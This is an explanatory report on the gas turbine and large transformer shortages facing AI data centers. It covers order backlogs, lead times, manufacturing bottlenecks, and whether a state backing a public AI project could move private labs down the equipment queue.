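# Gas turbines and large transformers as scarce equipment that a state could allocate in competition with private AI labs

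## What are gas turbines and large transformers, and why does a data center need them?

A gas turbine is an engine that burns natural gas to turn a shaft, which spins an electric generator in a power plant. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel along power lines, then lower it so that buildings can use it. Demand for both has grown. The largest data centers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) now draw as much power as a city, and the makers of the biggest turbines and transformers have full order books for years ahead.

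Suppose one or more states set up a public project to develop frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, in competition with private labs (the companies that develop such systems and the cloud and data-center firms that build for them). Both sides would need the same turbines and transformers, and the government behind the public project could decide who gets them first. How much would that delay the private labs, and would it be more effective than controlling electricity itself?

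### How a gas turbine makes electricity

A gas turbine has three sections, which the U.S. Department of Energy describes in *How Gas Turbine Power Plants Work*. A compressor draws in air and pressurizes it. In the combustion section, injectors spray fuel into that air, and the mixture burns at more than 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,100 degrees Celsius). The hot gas then expands through rows of blades in the turbine section, spinning a shaft that drives both the compressor and the generator.

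A turbine generally produces more electricity from the same fuel when its gas is hotter, but its metal parts limit how hot the gas can be. Gas in a typical power-plant turbine can reach 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, while some of the critical metals can withstand only 1,500 to 1,700, so designers divert air from the compressor to cool the parts in the hot stream. Those parts are among the hardest to manufacture.

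A simple-cycle plant lets the hot exhaust escape. The department puts the efficiency of such plants at 20 to 35 percent. That range now looks slightly low, since the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia rates its mid-sized AE64.3A turbine at 36.9 percent, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. In a combined-cycle plant, a boiler called a heat recovery steam generator uses the exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine, as GE Vernova's *How a combined cycle power plant produces electricity* explains. This raises efficiency to around 60 percent.

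Adding the steam side also gets more power from each scarce gas turbine. One AE64.3A makes 78 megawatts (MW) by itself, and the smallest combined-cycle plant that Ansaldo builds around it makes 120 MW. Even so, the turbine shortage has pushed many developers away from combined cycle. Fortune (2026) reported that data-center developers want combined-cycle plants but struggle to get the turbines for them, and that simple-cycle units have become one of the most common types in their plans.

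Gas turbines also differ in size. Heavy-duty turbines are physically large and built for power plants, and their compressors typically raise the air pressure less than twentyfold. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted from jet engines. They are compact and typically raise the pressure more than thirtyfold. A common aeroderivative, the LM2500, makes about 34 MW. The AE64.3A is small for a heavy-duty turbine. GE Vernova's *How it works* lists the company's 7F.05 at 225 MW, and the 80 large turbines that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had on order in mid-2026 totaled 35 gigawatts (GW), averaging about 440 MW each.

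Small turbines are quicker to bring into service. GE Vernova told investors that a customer can commission an aeroderivative turbine in about six months, while a heavy-duty turbine might need another 18 months of site work after it leaves the factory.

### What a transformer does

The simplest power transformer has two coils of wire around a shared iron core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and this field induces a voltage in the other coil. Each coil's voltage is proportional to its number of turns. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, it has ten times the voltage and, because the transformer loses almost no power, about a tenth of the current.

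Engineers raise the voltage because current heats wires. Power is voltage times current, but the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the loss in a given wire to a hundredth. On an ordinary three-phase line, the current in each phase is I = P / (√3 × V). One gigawatt at 345 kilovolts (kV), a common transmission voltage in the United States, therefore needs roughly 1,700 amperes per phase. At 480 volts, about the voltage used by equipment inside a data center, it would need 1.2 million amperes. Power is therefore carried at high voltage to the edge of the site, and the voltage is lowered in stages from there.

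Three kinds of transformer handle those stages:

- A generator step-up transformer stands at the power plant and raises the generator's output to transmission voltage.
- A substation transformer lowers transmission voltage where a town or a large customer takes power from the grid.
- A distribution transformer makes the last reduction, to a level safe for the user. Homes, businesses and data centers all rely on this kind, as the U.S. Department of Energy noted in *Energy Department Researches Distribution Transformer Types and Demand Drivers* (2024).

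Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), or voltage times current, which is usually slightly higher than the useful power in megawatts. A large power transformer is usually defined as one rated at 100 MVA or more, which in practice means step-up and substation units. These are also the hardest to get. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which buyers waited an average of 144 weeks for step-up units and 128 weeks for power transformers, while supplies of distribution transformers had improved.

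Manufacturers design large transformers around the buyer's voltages and site. A transformer half built for a private customer may therefore not fit anywhere else, which probably limits what a government could do with it. A government would have more flexibility if it redirected the factory's next free production slot.

### From the power line to the server hall

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is close to 1 GW. Its eight buildings each have 103 MW for computing equipment, or 824 MW in total before cooling and other overheads. The research group Epoch AI tracks the site in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* using satellite images and company statements. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on September 10, 2026 that six of the buildings had been handed over to the customer, and Epoch AI expects the other two to follow by early November.

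Grid power reaches the campus through two substations, which the contractor Mortenson lists in *Abilene Data Center Development* as 200 MW at 138 kV and 1 GW at 345 kV. According to Giga Energy, which sells such equipment, power follows much the same path from there at most data centers. Substation transformers step it down to medium voltage, smaller transformers reduce it to 415 or 480 volts, and switchboards distribute it across the building. Power supplies at the racks then convert it to the low-voltage direct current that chips use.

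The buildings went up roughly one after another. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller substation, which dates from 2022, could power the first two, but the other six needed the 1 GW substation or on-site generators. Epoch AI also estimates that each building cost about $3.9 billion, including chips, so a substation delayed by a missing transformer would leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

Abilene also has ten gas turbines, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. A permit notice from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality lists five of them as simple-cycle LM2500s of 34.1 MW each. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, puts the finished plant's capacity at 360 MW, less than a third of what the two substations can deliver.

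Plants like this one, which supply a data center directly instead of through the public grid, are called "behind the meter". Developers have announced many of them. *The Power Behind AI*, a 2026 report by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues for an environmental advocacy group, found 74 gas plants planned for American data centers, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. Fortune, using figures from the research firm BloombergNEF, put the total at 126 GW. Both totals are for planned plants, and developers may not have ordered turbines for all of them.

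### How many machines a gigawatt takes

A utility filing from Louisiana, where Meta is building a campus in Richland Parish, provides the best count of the heavy-duty machines a data center needs. Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, asked state regulators to approve three combined-cycle units of 754 MW each, 2,262 MW in all, and a new 500 kV line, as Power Magazine reported in *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation*. Each unit is a "1×1", meaning it has one gas turbine and one steam turbine. The regulators approved the plan in August 2025 by four votes to one, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy has since added seven more combined-cycle units, totaling 5.2 GW, for the same campus, S&P Global reported a year later.

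At that unit size, two heavy-duty gas turbines are more than enough for a 1 GW campus. With smaller turbines, the campus would need many more.

| Machine | Output of one unit | Units for 1 GW, without spares |
|---|---|---|
| LM2500 aeroderivative, simple cycle | 34.1 MW | 30 |
| AE64.3A heavy-duty, simple cycle | 78 MW | 13 |
| 7F.05 heavy-duty, simple cycle | 225 MW | 5 |
| 1×1 combined-cycle unit (one gas turbine, one steam turbine) | 754 MW | 2 |

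Real projects fall within this range. E&E News reported in *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* that Texas regulators gave the developer Fermi America permission for 93 turbines to supply more than 5 GW near Amarillo. That is roughly 18 turbines per gigawatt. The counts in the table are minimums because turbines stop for maintenance and sometimes fail, and a campus without a grid connection has to own its own spares.

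A 1 GW campus powered by combined-cycle units would need an estimated six to nine large power transformers. The estimate is based on a 500 kV substation that Mortenson built for a solar farm, which has three transformers of 295 MVA each. The campus would need four transformers of that size, or five if it had to keep running after losing one. The power plant would also need step-up transformers, one or two for each combined-cycle unit depending on whether the gas and steam turbines share a generator. A campus that runs entirely on aeroderivatives could need fewer large transformers, perhaps none, because a 34 MW generator can feed through a transformer well below the 100 MVA threshold.

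Some of the equipment is far from the campus. Vantage Data Centers has proposed a 1.3 GW campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, with its own 40-acre substation, according to the Ozaukee Press article *Data center power line plan filed with PSC*. To serve the campus and other growing demand in the region, the transmission company ATC plans two new double-circuit lines and up to five new substations, according to its *Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* fact sheet. Some substations only switch lines and have no large transformer, so the number of substations is a poor guide to the number of transformers. But the estimate of six to nine transformers leaves out any that the wider grid needs.

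The Louisiana case also shows that the buyer is often not the lab. Entergy is building the power plants, and the public version of its filing blacked out Meta's name and referred only to "the Customer". GE Vernova attributes about 80 percent of the gas-turbine capacity it has under contract to traditional power companies and 20 percent to data centers, but some of that 80 percent presumably serves data centers through the grid. A government that wanted to move private labs down the queue therefore could not rely on the order book to identify them.

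### How the order book works

Manufacturers of gas turbines report two kinds of claim on their future output. Firm backlog is equipment under signed orders that has not yet been delivered. A slot reservation is a paid claim on a future production slot, which the customer may later convert into a firm order. In July 2026, GE Vernova reported 53 GW of firm backlog and 63 GW of reservations. Siemens Energy's 15 GW of bookings in the spring quarter of 2026 included reservations that customers had converted into orders. Comparisons between manufacturers need care because Mitsubishi Heavy Industries publishes a contract backlog for its large turbines only.

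Lead time is the time from order to delivery, which is sometimes much shorter than the time from order to electricity. At Abilene, the developer, Crusoe, ordered turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and finished its 360 MW plant in January 2026, according to Cleanview, so ordering, delivery and installation took about thirteen months. By contrast, GE Vernova expects the heavy-duty turbines it ships in 2030 or 2031 to start producing power in 2032 or 2033.

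## How long is the queue for gas turbines, and what keeps it long?

A customer who orders a large gas turbine from GE Vernova at the end of 2026 will probably receive it in 2031. GE Vernova has the longest order book of the three companies that build most of the world's heavy-duty turbines. The other two are Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan.

| Maker | Latest total | Firm backlog | Slot reservations | Expansion plans |
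|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW (September 2026) | 53 GW (June 2026) | 63 GW (June 2026) | From 20 GW a year in late 2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 95 GW (mid-2026) | 69 GW | 26 GW | Further expansion announced in November 2026 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW (mid-2026) | 35 GW, large turbines only | No separate figure | Doubling of capacity, announced in 2025 |

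GE Vernova's gas turbine total, not all of it firm orders, was 122 GW in its third-quarter results of October 28 (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street*, 2026). The company now expects to end the year with at least 130 GW, up from the 125 GW it forecast in July. The total has almost doubled from 62 GW in the autumn of 2025, of which 29 GW was firm (Utility Dive, *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows*, 2025). Press reports often call the whole total a backlog, as *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) did in July, but less than half of those 116 GW were firm orders.

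Siemens Energy's queue has probably grown since mid-2026 as well. Orders in its gas division, which sells turbines and maintenance, rose 45.9 percent to €32.8 billion in the year to September, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026), a report on a Turkish financial site. Rhein-Zeitung's *Energietechnik* (2026) reports that the company's entire order book is €164 billion, almost four times its annual revenue. That ratio is a poor guide to the wait for a turbine because the order book also includes grid equipment, wind turbines and maintenance contracts that run for many years.

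### From gigawatts to years

Until the middle of 2026, GE Vernova shipped about 3 GW of gas turbines a quarter. In July, it told investors that it would ship 5 GW a quarter from then on, or 20 GW a year (GE Vernova, 2026). At that rate, the 122 GW queue would keep its factories busy for 6.1 years, until late 2032. Yet the company was still selling 2031 slots in July.

The gap exists mainly because the factories are speeding up. Suppose GE Vernova ships 5 GW in the last quarter of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, as planned, and about 27 GW in 2029, midway between its 2028 and 2030 targets. It would then have shipped 106 GW by the end of 2030. The remaining 16 GW would take roughly half of 2031, so the queue is just under five years long. This is close to the company's July forecast that by the end of the year it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and have sold more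 than half of its 2031 slots.

The same estimate is rougher for Siemens Energy. If it also ships about 20 GW a year, its 95 GW queue would take a little less than five years to clear, and any increase in production would shorten that.

Delivery times also differ between machines, which an average across the whole order book does not show. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described customers who use aeroderivative turbines until their heavy-duty machines are ready, with up to 24 months between the two shipments. Delivery dates depend on the customer too. A utility whose gas pipeline will not be finished until 2031 has no use for a turbine in 2029, so the maker may have an earlier slot free for another buyer even when its order book looks full.

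A state that launched a public AI project at the end of 2026 and joined the queue like any other customer would therefore get its heavy-duty turbines in about 2031. After the site work, they would start producing power in 2032 or 2033. That is a long wait in AI, and it's the main reason a government might want to go to the front of the queue.

### What a slot reservation buys

More than half of GE Vernova's queue consists of reservations from customers who have paid for a place but have not yet placed a final order. The 53 GW of firm orders it had in June would alone keep its factories busy for less than three years at the new rate of output.

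Large advance payments from customers have increased turbine makers' cash flow. GE Vernova's free cash flow rose to $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to down payments on turbine orders and slot reservations, along with more orders for electrical equipment. It is using customers' down payments to pay for its factory expansion. Siemens Energy's free cash flow before tax rose from €4.66 billion to €8.8 billion in a year, partly because of customer advances and new capacity reservations.

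Strazik said GE Vernova counts a reservation as a firm order only once the power plant has a credible schedule, which has to cover the gas pipeline and the engineering and construction firm that will build the plant. Such firms are short of capacity, so a customer may hold a reservation for a long time because of delays outside the turbine factory.

GE Vernova expected enough reservations to become orders in the second half of 2026 for firm backlog to overtake reservations by the end of the year. These conversions add to the value of orders without adding customers to the queue, so the order figures overstate the queue's growth. In the third quarter, the company's orders for all its products rose 96 percent to $29.3 billion, while its combined gas-turbine backlog and reservations grew by only 6 GW.

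Gas equipment ordered in the first half of 2026 cost over 20 percent more than equipment ordered in the last quarter of 2025. GE Vernova attributed the increase to the conversion of higher-priced reservations into orders, which suggests that the customer and the company agree on at least an approximate price when the reservation is made. If so, customers who reserved early may now hold slots worth more than they agreed to pay.

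That makes the right to sell or transfer a slot valuable. The contracts are private, and the deposit, cancellation cost and transfer rules probably vary by customer. A customer whose project has collapsed would want to use the slot for another project or sell it, while the maker would prefer to take it back and resell it at the current price. Developers traded slots during the turbine boom of about 2000.

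A government that wants turbines quickly would do much less damage by taking a slot from a reservation holder with no pipeline or builder than by taking a half-built turbine from a power plant under construction. Taking the slot would also delay private labs less if the holder was unlikely to use it on time.

### How much of the queue is for data centers?

Data centers accounted for about 20 percent of GE Vernova's contracted capacity in July, or 23 GW. The total covers about 100 customers in 26 countries.

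Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue reaffirms outlook as orders jump*, a summary of press coverage from October 2025, reported that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) held about a third of the paid reservations. That share isn't directly comparable with the figure above because it excludes firm orders. A third of the 33 GW then reserved is 11 GW, which was 18 percent of reservations and firm orders combined. If both figures are right, direct purchases for data centers roughly doubled in nine months while their share of the queue hardly changed. The increase may be somewhat smaller, since the 2025 figure leaves out data-center developers that are not hyperscalers.

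The 20 percent also leaves out turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers. Entergy's ten units for Meta's Louisiana campus alone total about 7.5 GW, including their steam turbines.

Nobody has published a reliable total for such indirect purchases. If a quarter of the other 80 percent were meant for data centers, data centers would account for 40 percent of GE Vernova's queue instead of 20. A government that delayed only the direct purchases would then miss half of the capacity it was trying to reach.

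Siemens Energy has said it wants to keep data centers at about a quarter of its turbine business, which would be about 24 GW of its 95 GW. Together with GE Vernova's 23 GW, direct purchases would total about 47 GW worldwide, around a third of the 126 to 143 GW of gas plants that developers have planned for data centers in the United States alone. Many of those plans must therefore rely on utilities, other suppliers or turbines that no one has ordered yet.

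A manufacturer that limits sales to eager data center customers most likely does so because the AI boom could end. Siemens Energy's share price fell in the autumn of 2026 partly because of worries that the United States might regulate AI more strictly, and its chief executive, Christian Bruch, responded that data centers were only part of the business, according to cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf* (2026). Maintenance revenue is another likely reason. Services made up half of GE Vernova's $176 billion order book in July, and a utility that runs a turbine around the clock for decades needs more servicing than a data center that uses one for a few years while waiting for a grid connection.

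Private labs thus already face mild rationing by the makers, even without government involvement. If Siemens Energy keeps to its limit, a lab can't buy as many slots as it is willing to pay for.

### What limits output

A new turbine factory would not by itself end the shortage, because some of the parts come from a few specialized suppliers. The most difficult parts are the spinning blades and the stationary vanes that direct hot gas onto them.

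To make a cooled blade, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy around a ceramic core, then dissolves the core to leave narrow channels for cooling air. For the most demanding blades, it also controls how the metal solidifies so the whole blade forms as a single crystal. Ordinary metal consists of many crystals, and in extreme heat it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Small flaws can ruin a casting. Few foundries can make these blades at the size a power-plant turbine needs, and the same companies often supply jet engine makers.

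The rotor needs large forgings, which are metal parts shaped by a heavy press. These also come from a limited number of plants, and a new press takes years to order and install. GE Vernova's Strazik said in July that the company could see enough castings and forgings arriving in 2027 to raise output to 24 GW a year in 2028. It had also secured what he called significant supply-chain capacity for the step to 30 GW, though he did not say how much.

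In its own factories, GE Vernova is mostly adding machine tools. It had installed 325 by July and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. It will need more to reach 30 GW, but plans to fit them inside its existing buildings. It has rearranged the work to free up floor space, and in July it bought a small automation company, Robotech, to put more robots on the line.

New machines need trained workers to run them. Utility Dive (2025) reported that GE Vernova had already added hundreds of manufacturing workers. At its turbine factory in Greenville, South Carolina, the company hired people about a year before it needed them and had them work beside experienced staff. Its chief financial officer, Ken Parks, said they were relatively underused while they trained. A manufacturer that waits for orders before hiring will therefore be slow to respond, but if it hires early, it risks paying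 for workers it turns out not to need.

Testing can also lengthen the queue. A large turbine needs a purpose-built test stand with its own fuel supply and a way to absorb the power, and each stand can hold only one machine at a time. For established models, whose designs the maker has already proved, testing is probably a smaller constraint than castings. It matters more for new designs and for companies trying to enter the market.

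Overhauls of existing turbines will take up some of the capacity used to build new ones. The HA, GE Vernova's largest and most efficient model, makes up more than half of the gigawatts the company has under contract. About 130 HA turbines are running now, and the company counts 325 in service or under contract. A turbine that runs continuously needs a major overhaul about every four years. At that rate, 130 turbines would need about 33 overhauls a year, and 325 would need about 81. Strazik expects the company to need part of its enlarged capacity for this work by the mid-2030s, so output of 30 GW of new turbines a year may not last.

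### Why the makers expand cautiously

Manufacturers have been through a boom like this before. In the late 1990s, several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent power companies rushed to build gas plants. They ordered turbines years ahead, sometimes without a definite site. Then the market collapsed. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, lenders became wary of the whole sector, and the new plants had created more capacity than many regions needed. Customers cancelled orders, leaving manufacturers with factories that were too large.

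The business slumped again in the 2010s as wind and solar power became cheaper. In November 2017 Siemens, whose turbine business is now part of Siemens Energy, announced about 6,900 job cuts, most of them in its power and gas division. It estimated that the world's manufacturers could build around 400 large gas turbines a year but that customers would buy only about 110. A few weeks later GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business.

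Given that history, GE Vernova understandably prefers to add machines to existing buildings and pay for them with customers' deposits. If demand falls, it will have less to write off and can use some of the machines to make spare parts. The company is also careful about when it expands. On the July call, Goldman Sachs analyst Joe Ritchie recalled that it had linked further increases in capacity to a total of around five times annual output. The present total is six times current output but only about four times the planned 30 GW. By that rule, GE Vernova would have no reason to go beyond 30 GW until the total reached about 150 GW.

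A turbine maker that fears another slump will not build a factory just because a public AI project needs turbines for a few years. Unless the government paid for new capacity or guaranteed future purchases, the project would mostly get its turbines by delaying other buyers in the queue.

### When could the shortage ease?

New contracts may be slowing, though the evidence is thin. GE Vernova signed 20 GW of orders and reservations in the second quarter of 2026. In the third, its total of unshipped orders and reservations grew by 6 GW, so it signed about 11 GW if it shipped the 5 GW it had planned. That is still more than double its planned shipments. Contracts also arrive unevenly. GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it had signed 12 GW in the third quarter of 2025 and expected to sign more than 20 GW in the fourth. To reach its latest target of 130 GW by the end of 2026, the company needs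 to sign at least 13 GW in the final quarter.

The queue will shorten only if the company signs fewer gigawatts than it ships, or if its output grows faster than its total. The table shows what could happen between 2027 and 2030. It starts from 130 GW at the end of 2026 and assumes the same rising output as before, or 101 GW over the four years.

| New contracts each year, 2027–2030 | Total at the end of 2030 | Years of work at 30 GW a year |
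|---|---|---|
| 15 GW | 89 GW | 3.0 |
| 30 GW | 149 GW | 5.0 |
| 50 GW | 229 GW | 7.6 |

The 50 GW row is close to GE Vernova's pace in 2025, when the company signed 8 GW, 9 GW and 12 GW in the first three quarters and expected to sign more than 20 GW in the fourth. In the 15 GW row, new contracts fall by 70 percent and stay at that level. Even then, a customer who ordered at the end of 2030 could wait about three years. On these assumptions, higher output alone won't bring the wait back down to one or two years until the early 2030s at the earliest.

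Cancellations could shorten the queue much sooner. If customers gave up half of the 63 GW of reservations that GE Vernova held in June, they would free about 31 GW, or slightly more than a year of production at the 2030 rate. Customers might cancel because AI investment fell, or because a shortage of pipelines and construction firms left them unable to use their turbines. Some American regions have already halted construction of new data centers as their grids and power plants reach their limits, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). But the power shortage can also lead developers to buy their own turbines, so it could either shorten or lengthen the queue.

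The makers expect demand to hold up. Strazik said active discussions with customers covered slots in 2032 and beyond, but he was not ready to say when they would sign. He considered supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines well balanced over the next six years but was less sure about smaller machines, whose makers are also trying to profit from the shortage. Siemens Energy forecast revenue growth of 14 to 16 percent for the year to September 2027, led by its gas and grid businesses. Both companies have a reason to sound confident, since they ask customers to pay years in advance. But they also risk their own factories if they are wrong, and their expansion plans suggest that neither expects a collapse like the one after 2001.

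## How long is the wait for large transformers, and what keeps it long?

A customer who orders a large power transformer for an American site at the end of 2026 will probably wait two to three years, about half as long as for a heavy-duty gas turbine. Some buyers report waits of about four years.

### Lead times by type

The most systematic figures come from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which benchmarks lead times and publishes an average for each type of equipment. Its *Making the connection* (2025) notes that these averages group transformers by type, not voltage, so a modest substation unit counts the same as one for a 500 kV line. For 2026, the firm has given upper limits and ranges instead of averages. Its analyst Ben Boucher gave one figure to the trade publication Channel Dive, and tED magazine's *US Data Center Electrical Equipment Market Surges* reported another from a company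 release.

The other estimates in the table come from people in the business. Andreas Schierenbeck, who runs the largest transformer maker, Hitachi Energy, described the wait for his own company's transformers in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). The estimate in *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026) comes from Fayyaz, a market analyst. The longest estimate comes from the consultancy PwC, as reported in pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). A manufacturers' association gave Utility Dive the figure for distribution transformers.

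| Equipment | Wait | Date | Kind of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) | Second quarter of 2025 | Survey average | Power Magazine |
| Generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks (33 months) | Second quarter of 2025 | Survey average | Power Magazine |
| Large transformers from Hitachi Energy | Up to 40 months | January 2026 | Maker's statement | S&P Global |
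| Large power transformers | Over 24 months, or 36 to 48 for some specialized units | March 2026 | Analyst's estimate | Fayyaz |
| Large power transformers | Up to 3 years | 2026 | Analyst's upper limit | Channel Dive |
| Critical components for data centers | 18 to 36 months | 2026 | Analysts' range | tED magazine |
| High-capacity transformers | Up to 4 years | May 2026 | Consultants' upper limit | pv magazine |
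| Distribution transformers | A year or more | 2026 | Association's statement | Utility Dive |

Most of the increase came between 2021 and 2024, when the average wait rose from about 50 weeks to 120, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lead times have quadrupled since 2022, but that would require a starting point of about six months. A wait of 128 weeks is about two and a half times Wood Mackenzie's 50. A 2024 International Energy Agency survey found a smaller increase, with waits almost doubling since 2021.

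The average wait is two and a half years, but some buyers may wait just over four. Harding and Ottinger's *Gridlocked* quotes Wood Mackenzie's range for large transformers in April 2024, which was 80 to 210 weeks. NIAC, a federal advisory council, apparently mistook the average for the maximum in a draft of *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), where it presumed that 120 weeks was the longest wait.

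Buyers who need very high voltages or unusual designs probably wait longest, since fewer factories can build those transformers. Makers also set aside capacity for customers with long-term agreements. Customers who still buy transformer by transformer will need luck to get a slot, according to Schierenbeck, cited in *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026).

At the other extreme, the broker Patrick Tarver told Power Magazine that there was no shortage, and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage in 12 to 14 months. He counts from the approval of the first engineering drawings rather than from the order. He also complains that utilities' lists of approved vendors shut out alternative suppliers, so many buyers could not easily buy from him.

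Still, his figure is close to the 7 to 14 months that Fayyaz says large transformers took before the pandemic. If design, materials and manufacture take about a year, the rest of today's 29-month average is mostly queueing. A public AI project with first claim on a factory slot would therefore still wait about a year, roughly a year and a half less than the average buyer.

### The shortfall, the prices and the imports

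Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* (Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske) estimates that the supply of power transformers in the United States falls 30 percent short of demand and that 80 percent of that supply is imported. It also estimates that unit costs have risen since 2019 by 77 percent for power transformers and 45 percent for step-up units. For distribution transformers, it puts the deficit at only 6 percent and the import share at half, though prices have risen by 78 to 95 percent. Power Magazine gives Wood Mackenzie's distribution deficit for 2025 as 10 percent.

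The 30 percent gap compares a year's demand with a year's supply. If every unserved buyer joined the queue, a gap of that size would add about five months to the wait each year. Yet *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, reports that the average wait for a power transformer fell by ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Some of the unserved buyers have therefore probably postponed or cancelled their projects, both of which the paper mentions, or are making old transformers last longer.

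Scarcity explains much of the price increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had grown fourfold. Boucher said in T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges* that by 2026, some makers were demanding 20 percent more from customers with year-old orders to keep the delivery date. The largest cloud companies paid because missing a launch would cost them more.

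### Where the demand comes from

American demand for step-up transformers grew by 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, but data centers did not start the shortage. Boucher and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to renewable energy, since each new project needs its own transformer. Annual solar installations grew by more than 400 percent over the same period.

Demand for substation transformers rose by 116 percent. The causes include new wind and solar farms, storm damage, the replacement of old equipment and general growth in electricity use. That growth was modest at first, with American electricity demand rising by 7 percent between 2019 and 2024 after falling by 1 percent in the previous decade. Boucher and colleagues list effects of data centers and new factories on the market for distribution transformers, switchgear and wire, but not for large power transformers.

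Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, modeled annual US equipment needs until 2030. They found that replacing old transformers accounts for a growing share of the total as the grid ages, so demand would stay high even if data-center construction slowed.

Data centers are becoming the largest source of growth in electricity demand. Wood Mackenzie expects their American capacity to rise from 24 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030, which would account for 68 percent of that growth, according to tED magazine. Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) projects that spending on power equipment for data centers will rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to $65 billion in 2030, or 30 percent of a $215 billion market.

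Yao and Dvorkin attribute as much as two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall to data centers, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. But transformers that directly serve data centers make up only about 2 percent of the equipment capacity the country needs in 2027 in Yao and Dvorkin's moderate-growth case. Data centers must therefore affect the market for large transformers mostly through the substations and power plants that utilities and other companies build for them. This means that utilities often place the orders, as they do for turbines.

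### Why production is slow to expand

Engineers design each large transformer for one site. American utilities also ask for custom versions of even small parts, which Thomas and colleagues say restricts output further. Workers build the core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up in one direction so that the core magnetizes easily and wastes little energy.

Cleveland-Cliffs' Butler Works in Pennsylvania is the only American producer of grain-oriented electrical steel (GOES), according to SteelOrbis' *Cleveland-Cliffs hosts US energy officials at Butler Works to showcase GOES expansion*. Many transformer makers have to buy this steel, or half-finished cores, abroad. At Yao and Dvorkin's average quantities, a 300 MVA transformer would contain about 310 tons of steel of all kinds and 20 tons of copper.

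Skilled workers wind the copper into coils by hand, and a new factory has to train them before it can reach full output. Thomas and colleagues report that makers cite labor shortages as a key reason for not expanding. The copper wire is also a bottleneck because few suppliers make it to the required specifications.

Other parts come from specialized suppliers too. Pressboard, a dense board made from wood fiber, insulates the windings, and North America has traditionally imported it from Europe. Bushings are insulated conductors that carry current through the wall of the steel tank. A tap changer adjusts the number of turns in use to keep the voltage steady as demand rises and falls. A transformer cannot ship if any of these parts is missing.

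After assembly, the transformer goes to a high-voltage test bay, where engineers apply surges that imitate lightning and run the unit hot. If it fails, workers may have to open the tank, rebuild a winding and test it again. The test bay can be full even when the factory has spare floor space.

Transformer makers are as wary of a slump as turbine makers. They cut capacity during an earlier period of weak demand, when customers could get a transformer within months. Boucher told Channel Dive that some makers worry the data-center boom is a bubble. Schierenbeck told S&P Global that Hitachi Energy expands only where existing orders or capacity agreements secure the output. One such agreement, with the German utility E.ON, is worth $700 million.

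### New factories

Even so, companies have announced several large expansions in North America. The table draws on Power Magazine, pv magazine, SteelOrbis and T&D World's *Powering the Grid*.

| Company and site | Product | Investment | Added capacity | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | Transformers | — | 30 percent more U.S. production | 2026 |
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | $421 million | Its first U.S. plant for them | Early 2027 |
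| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | $340 million | New plant | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | $457 million | Largest U.S. plant of its kind | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Varennes, Quebec | Large power transformers | C$270 million | Nearly triple the present output | — |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | Transformers | $40 million | 70 percent more output | — |
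| Hitachi Energy, London, Ontario | Insulation | C$479 million | New plant | 2028 |
| Cleveland-Cliffs, Butler, Pennsylvania | Electrical steel | $200 million | Up to 25 percent more output | Early 2028 |

The two new American plants for large power transformers open in 2027 and 2028, and each will need time to train its workers, so they will do little for anyone who needs a transformer before about 2028. Schierenbeck told McDonnell that his company's planned $1 billion of new American capacity was probably not enough to close the gap. Steel is another limit, because American factories will have to import more of it if they raise their output by much more than the 25 percent that Butler Works plans to add.

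### Which shortages are easing?

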